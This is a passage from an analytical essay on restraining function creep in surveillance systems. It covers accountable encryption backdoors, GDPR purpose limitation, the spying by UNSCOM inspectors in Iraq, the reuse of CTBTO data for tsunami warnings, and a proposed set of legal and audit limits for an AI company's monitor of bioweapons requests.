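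Police access to encrypted messages raises a related problem, because whoever holds a master key can use it without anyone noticing. Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer (2021), in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, worked out what it would take to make secret use impossible. Their system has users, police, a judge and a public ledger, a record that anyone can read and nobody can erase. Its designers choose three functions at the outset:

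- p(w) decides whether the system permits a warrant w at all. It could cap the number of targets or restrict the types of data.
- t(w) determines what the public learns about the warrant, which might be only that it exists.
- θ(w, meta) decides whether a message falls within the warrant, judging by metadata such as the sender or receiver.

Police who want to read somebody's messages must get a judge's approval, then activate the warrant by posting on the ledger a proof that p(w) = 1, the information t(w), and a locked version of the warrant. Each user's app then fetches the latest posting and attaches a second encrypted copy to every message. The police can open that copy only if the warrant covers the message under θ, and otherwise it reveals nothing to them. A thief with the police's key would also need an activated warrant that covers the message, so using the key would leave a trace,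 and the operators could issue new keys.

Kaptchuk explains in *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors* that the aim is to use mathematics to make the master key unusable when a warrant breaks the policy or no audit trail exists. The system's functions restrict which people are covered and, if the policy specifies them, which kinds of crime. Changing these functions would require a new setup, which users could notice, although a parliament could order it.

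The construction works only for messages sent after the police activate a warrant. Investigators usually want earlier messages too. Reading those without a master key requires extractable witness encryption, which locks a message so that only someone who can prove a stated fact can open it. Cryptographers think a general version of this tool is unlikely to exist. Green and colleagues prove that any accountable system for reading past messages would yield a specialised version of it, and suggest that such systems may be inherently open to abuse. An AI company that keeps readable chats for 30 days can already give investigators past messages without any cryptographic check.

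Green and colleagues say they are not proposing a system for real use, and they point out that determined criminals could encrypt their messages themselves. They also discuss earlier proposals that would limit surveillance by making each decryption expensive. This would raise m, the price of one more use in Volokh's cost-lowering slope. But Green and colleagues doubt that the police would tolerate arbitrary costs in legitimate cases.

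Police already read encrypted messages by exploiting undisclosed software flaws or secretly adding a "ghost" participant to a chat, and neither method leaves a public record. In *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors*, Kleppmann (2021) would prefer an explicit mechanism with safeguards, built so that nobody could use it for mass surveillance undetected. This challenges the premise that expansion would be harder without the system, because refusing to build an accountable tool may leave an unaccountable one in use. But the argument assumes that the police would give up the old methods, which no design can guarantee.

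### Committing to the rules in advance

Apple would have required organisations in two jurisdictions to supply each entry on its list of known child abuse images, and proposals for AI chips would require several states to sign each new ruleset. These rules limit additions to the target list. They fail if the organisations or states collude, and they do not limit function creep along other dimensions unless the designers require signatures for those changes too.

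A public log lets outsiders see a change but doesn't prevent it. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a system that combines a log with a commitment made before any data leave the phone. Each phone receives an access policy listing every permitted processing step, together with evidence about the software that guards the decryption key. The phone can check both against an approved list and record what it accepted. A policy widened later would then apply only to new uploads.

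Users can inspect their phones' records to see which policies their phones accepted, but someone would have to inspect every phone to be sure none received a different policy. A public log solves this by putting all the policies in one place. The evidence about the software relies on secure processors, the kind of hardware that the TEE.fail attack broke.

For AI data centres, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a design for an owner and an inspector who distrust each other's hardware. A device on the cluster's network connection hashes all traffic, while the owner keeps the readable text and a record of which inputs and outputs went into each hash. An inspector can later ask about a hash, and a verification facility recomputes the outputs to check whether they match.

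The size of each hashed batch determines how much data a check exposes and how much recomputation it takes. Hashing every small packet means storing many hashes but recomputing little per check, whereas checking one hash for a whole month would take a month of recomputation. With small batches, an inspector who wanted to read everything would have to request everything, and the owner would notice.

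### Purpose limitation in European law

Purpose limitation appears in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires an organisation to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". The rule does not forbid every new use. Article 6(4) requires the organisation to judge whether a new use is compatible by considering:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
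- the context of collection, including the person's relationship with the organisation
- how sensitive the data are
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption or replacing names with codes

If a company stores flagged chats to detect attempted fraud, using them to measure the fraud detector's error rate would probably be a compatible use, since the purposes are closely linked and users are not harmed. Selling advertisements based on the chats would probably be incompatible. Using them to decide whether someone gets a bank loan would be more clearly incompatible, because the consequences are serious and chatbot users would not expect them. The regulation treats scientific research, statistics and archiving in the public interest as compatible uses if the organisation takes suitable precautions.

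The test does not apply if the person consents, or if an EU or national law provides for the new use and is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests, including the investigation of crime. Police forces follow a separate 2016 directive, which lets them reuse data collected for one policing purpose for another if the law authorises this and the use is necessary and proportionate.

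Purpose limitation therefore restrains a company that wants to reuse data commercially much more than a police force that a statute allows to reuse it. This fits the history of Eurodac, where legislators changed the purpose themselves. Courts can still strike down a law that goes too far, as the EU's highest court did with the data retention rules behind Sweden's metadata policy.

The rule formally covers targets, recipients, consequences and retention. But the organisation itself tests whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose, usually in private, so a regulator needs to check its decisions. The maximum fine for a breach is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A vaguely stated purpose weakens the rest of the rule, because almost any use of chat logs is compatible with "safety".

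### Bans, expiry dates and judges

A criminal ban on other uses, like the one that protected COVIDSafe data, replaces the compatibility test with a list of permitted uses, which is much simpler to apply. An official who takes the data for any other purpose commits an offence, however closely related that purpose is. The ban works best against individual officials and police forces, where people risk their careers by breaking it. A parliament can still repeal it. It also does little where nobody would learn of a breach, so it is more useful when an outside body inspects access records.

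A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless its supporters win a vote to renew it, so opponents don't need a majority to repeal it. Opponents of the EU's temporary scanning rule lost this advantage at second reading, when stopping it took an absolute majority of all members of the European Parliament. A stronger clause would require a new majority for each renewal, an independent evaluation before the vote, and deletion of the data if the power lapses. Even a stronger clause would not limit the use of the power between votes.

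Requiring court approval for each target limits who can be monitored and sets how much suspicion is needed. Someone must name a target first, so approval cannot come before a scan of everybody, and a judge can only control later steps such as opening a flagged file or identifying its owner. Judges also tend to hear these requests from one side only, as in the later British site-blocking cases. A judge who approves a thousand unopposed requests a year gives much less protection than one who approves ten after hearing both sides, though the wording of the law may be the same.

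*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes an identity system for AI agents in China that would let agents act under pseudonyms the authorities could trace to a person. It treats technical limits on tracing as necessary but not sufficient, so it also calls for an independent oversight body with real powers, periodic review with expiry dates, and published totals of traces. It describes the strength of judicial oversight as "the decisive variable" and says this has to be examined country by country. It asks for the same limits on the power to shut down all of a person's agents at once, and this advice would also be useful to anyone designing a remote switch for chips.

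### The weapons inspectors in Iraq

International inspectors are a hard test of institutional restraint because they work under written mandates, often in hostile countries. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) spent much of the 1990s finding and destroying Iraq's banned weapons. Iraqi security units hid material from its inspectors, who began eavesdropping on those units in response.

According to TIME, the American inspector Scott Ritter persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to provide scanners that picked up the units' radio and mobile phone traffic, and inspectors carried them around the country in backpacks. By the end of 1997 UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, thought this was becoming too dangerous, and the taps were producing a large amount of information. Ritter told the Boston Globe that the United States then took over the eavesdropping and had not briefed UNSCOM on the results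 by the time he resigned. Butler denied letting the Americans take charge.

The purpose of this operation is hard to classify. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, reported that American officials called the intelligence they received a by-product of the inspectors' work. Klevnas, in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, reproduced a Washington Post report that the United States had intermittently monitored the coded radio of Saddam Hussein's inner circle for nearly three years. Inspectors had good reason to listen for people hiding weapons, but the same recordings could also help a government that wanted to overthrow Saddam. The target stayed the same, but there were new recipients who could use the material in other ways.

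A separate operation had no such justification, because the communications it intercepted had nothing to do with banned weapons. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, revealed that American agencies had used the UN teams as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. In 1996 UNSCOM had installed equipment to send pictures from cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, reports that the American technicians who installed and ran it hid antennas inside, which intercepted microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their units.

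The White House and State Department declined to comment directly, and Butler, his predecessor and the UN secretary-general all denied knowing about the operation. Ritter also suggested that CIA officers on an inspection team might have orchestrated a coup attempt in June 1996, but CBS News noted that he did not prove all his claims.

UNSCOM's narrow written purpose failed to constrain it because the commission depended on equipment and staff lent by governments, and the staff answered to those governments. In March 1999 a UN panel, most of whose members came from UNSCOM and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, and using monitoring only to fulfil Security Council resolutions. The panel also wanted future inspections to be "if anything, more intrusive" than before, so it evidently thought more intrusive inspections could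 still keep to one purpose.

These reforms came too late to save UNSCOM. Iraq was already refusing to cooperate, and the Arms Control Association wrote that the January and February reports might have fatally undermined the commission's credibility. The Security Council replaced the commission in December 1999.

The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and its treaties limit who may receive the information it collects. Its 1972 model safeguards agreement forbids the agency to share what it learns with any state, organisation or person, with narrow exceptions for its governing board and staff who need the information for safeguards. Inspected states may also object to particular inspectors. These rules address the weakness that damaged UNSCOM, but they depend on staff loyalty, and outsiders would normally learn of a breach only from a leak.

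### A second use that most people welcome

The nuclear test monitoring network is now also used for tsunami warnings, with little complaint. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) is building a system of 337 facilities to detect nuclear explosions anywhere on Earth, and many of its instruments also detect earthquakes. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami killed more than 230,000 people, the organisation began sending data to tsunami warning centres in March 2005, according to CTBTO. A formal agreement with UNESCO followed in 2010.

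Data from 164 seismic and underwater sound stations now go to 23 tsunami warning centres in 22 countries. CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning* says the data can arrive up to three minutes sooner than data from some other sources, and that they contributed to rapid alerts around the Pacific after Japan's 2011 earthquake. UNESCO approves the centres, and each country signs its own agreement. *The 15th anniversary of the 'Tsunami Agreement' between UNESCO and CTBTO* (Aliaga, 2025) counted 21 centres in 20 countries, so the arrangement has grown since.

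This is an example of Volokh's cost-lowering slippery slope with a good result. Nobody would have paid for a worldwide network like this just to gain a few minutes' warning, but once the stations existed, the extra use cost little. The new use also widened the network's targets and the recipients of its data. It is not function creep under Koops's definition, because the organisations acknowledged and negotiated the new purpose, and the CTBTO still describes test detection as the network's primary function.

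Several features made agreement easy. The instruments record the ground and the sea, so the new use exposes nobody's private life. Treaty signatories already had access to all the data, so no government gained a secret advantage from the change. Most of the benefits go to the countries that agreed to the monitoring. A scanner for private messages would share few of these features. A register of AI chips would share more because it records equipment, although a foreign competitor could benefit from knowing where the chips are.

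### Hard to repurpose, hard to correct

If lawyers or engineers had restricted the test-ban network to a single purpose, it could not have given tsunami warnings. Most restraints have a similar drawback, because they block good changes as well as bad ones.

Requirements for several signatures make the cost easy to calculate. Suppose five bodies vote on each change to a monitor's rules. Each wrongly approves a harmful change one time in ten and wrongly refuses a useful change one time in ten, and they judge independently. The figures are invented, but the pattern is general:

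| Signatures required | Chance that a harmful change passes | Chance that a useful change fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring five signatures instead of three makes a harmful change almost 900 times less likely, but a useful change then fails two times in five. The protection is much weaker than the table suggests if the bodies tend to make the same mistakes, for example because one government appoints them all.

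Errors in a hash list need correcting quickly. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) describes how people on the chat service Discord manipulated others into posting a particular image. Discord's safety team had added the matching hashes to its database because the material counted as CSAM, so the people tricked into posting it were flagged. The paper also notes that attackers can construct pictures that match other images' hashes in PhotoDNA and PDQ. A list that took months to amend would go on flagging the victims of such tricks. NCMEC could act on its audit within days because no outside body had to approve the removals.

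*Not Yet Another Digital ID* (2023) considers aid distribution with several registration sites that can't exchange data, perhaps because of a war. Assigning each household to one fixed site prevents anyone from registering twice, but people then can't collect aid elsewhere, which matters if they have to flee.

Designers can reduce the conflict by making a system easier to narrow than to widen. Removing an entry or shortening a retention period might need one signature, while widening the system needs four. Removals can also do harm, since an insider could delete the entry that would expose a friend, so the log should record them and another body should be able to reverse them. In an emergency, one body could add a target alone for 30 days, after which it would lapse unless the others confirmed it. The rule would need to stop that body from adding the same target again as soon as it lapsed.

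### A monitor that looks only for biological weapons

Suppose an AI company runs a monitor that flags only requests for help with making biological weapons. It examines conversations on the company's servers, trained staff review the flags, and the company refers serious cases to the authorities. A law and an agreement with outside auditors set the following limits:

| Dimension | Restraint | Who could lift it | What an outsider could observe |
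|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | A written policy tied to a legal definition; four of five bodies must sign any addition | Four of the bodies, or the legislature | Each change in a public log |
| People covered | The same monitor for every user, with no selection by country or employer | The company, by breaking the rule | Different treatment of matched test accounts |
| Threshold for a flag | Auditors rerun a fixed set of borderline questions every month | The company, until the next audit | The share of the test set that the monitor flags |
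| Recipients | One named agency; anyone else needs a court order for a named user | The legislature, or judges who approve too easily | Published totals of referrals and orders |
| Consequences | Human review before a ban or referral, then a delayed notice to the user and a right of appeal | The company, or a law that bans notices | Notices and the results of appeals |
| Retention | Automatic destruction of the keys to flagged text after 90 days unless a case is open | A court that orders preservation | An auditor's report, or an old chat produced as evidence |
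| Voluntary to compulsory | A law that bars officials from ordering searches for other subjects and expires after three years | The legislature | The bill and the vote |

The arrangement has a large gap because the company can read every conversation. It could run a second monitor for another subject, and the public log would stay accurate. Cryptography cannot prevent this unless the company stops holding readable text. The law therefore has to restrict searches of the conversations, whichever program performs them, and auditors need to see what else runs on the same data. Employees would also need legal protection to report a second monitor.

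Outside researchers could use the delayed notices to test whether the monitor flags harmless questions. They could open accounts and ask about organising a protest, for example. If the monitor secretly flagged 5% of such questions, the chance of receiving at least one notice after n questions would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 95% after 60 questions. The test works only if the company sends a notice for every flag, including those that reviewers dismiss, and it would not detect a second monitor that sent no notices.

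Published totals alone would be hard to interpret. If flags rose from 500 a day to 5,000, the cause could be more attempted misuse, more users or a looser threshold. The fixed test set shows whether the threshold changed. If the monitor used to flag 2% of the borderline questions and now flags 9% of the same ones, the company has changed the monitor. The company must not know which questions are in the set, or it could tune the monitor to pass.

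The legal definition of a biological weapon also leaves some room for expansion. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether a request falls under it depends partly on the user's reason for asking. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question about a virus. Reviewers could gradually become more suspicious of ordinary laboratory work even if the policy stayed the same. Publishing anonymised summaries of disputed cases would let biologists see whether this was happening.

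The policy also cannot be entirely public, because knowing exactly what triggers a flag would help an attacker avoid it. The company could publish a hash of the full text on the day the policy takes effect, show the text to the auditors, and release it a year later. Anyone could then check that the released text matched the hash. But an abusive rule could do harm within that year, so the public would depend on the auditors until the text was released.

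Suppose scientists discover an easier way to make a dangerous toxin, and the monitor misses questions about it. Under the emergency rule, one body could add the topic the same day, and the other signatories would have 30 days to confirm it. Officials could then use the same procedure to add chemical weapons, which many people would support, or illegal drugs, for which the case is weaker. The software would treat all three requests the same way, so the outcome would depend on which bodies held the five signatures and whether they were free to refuse.
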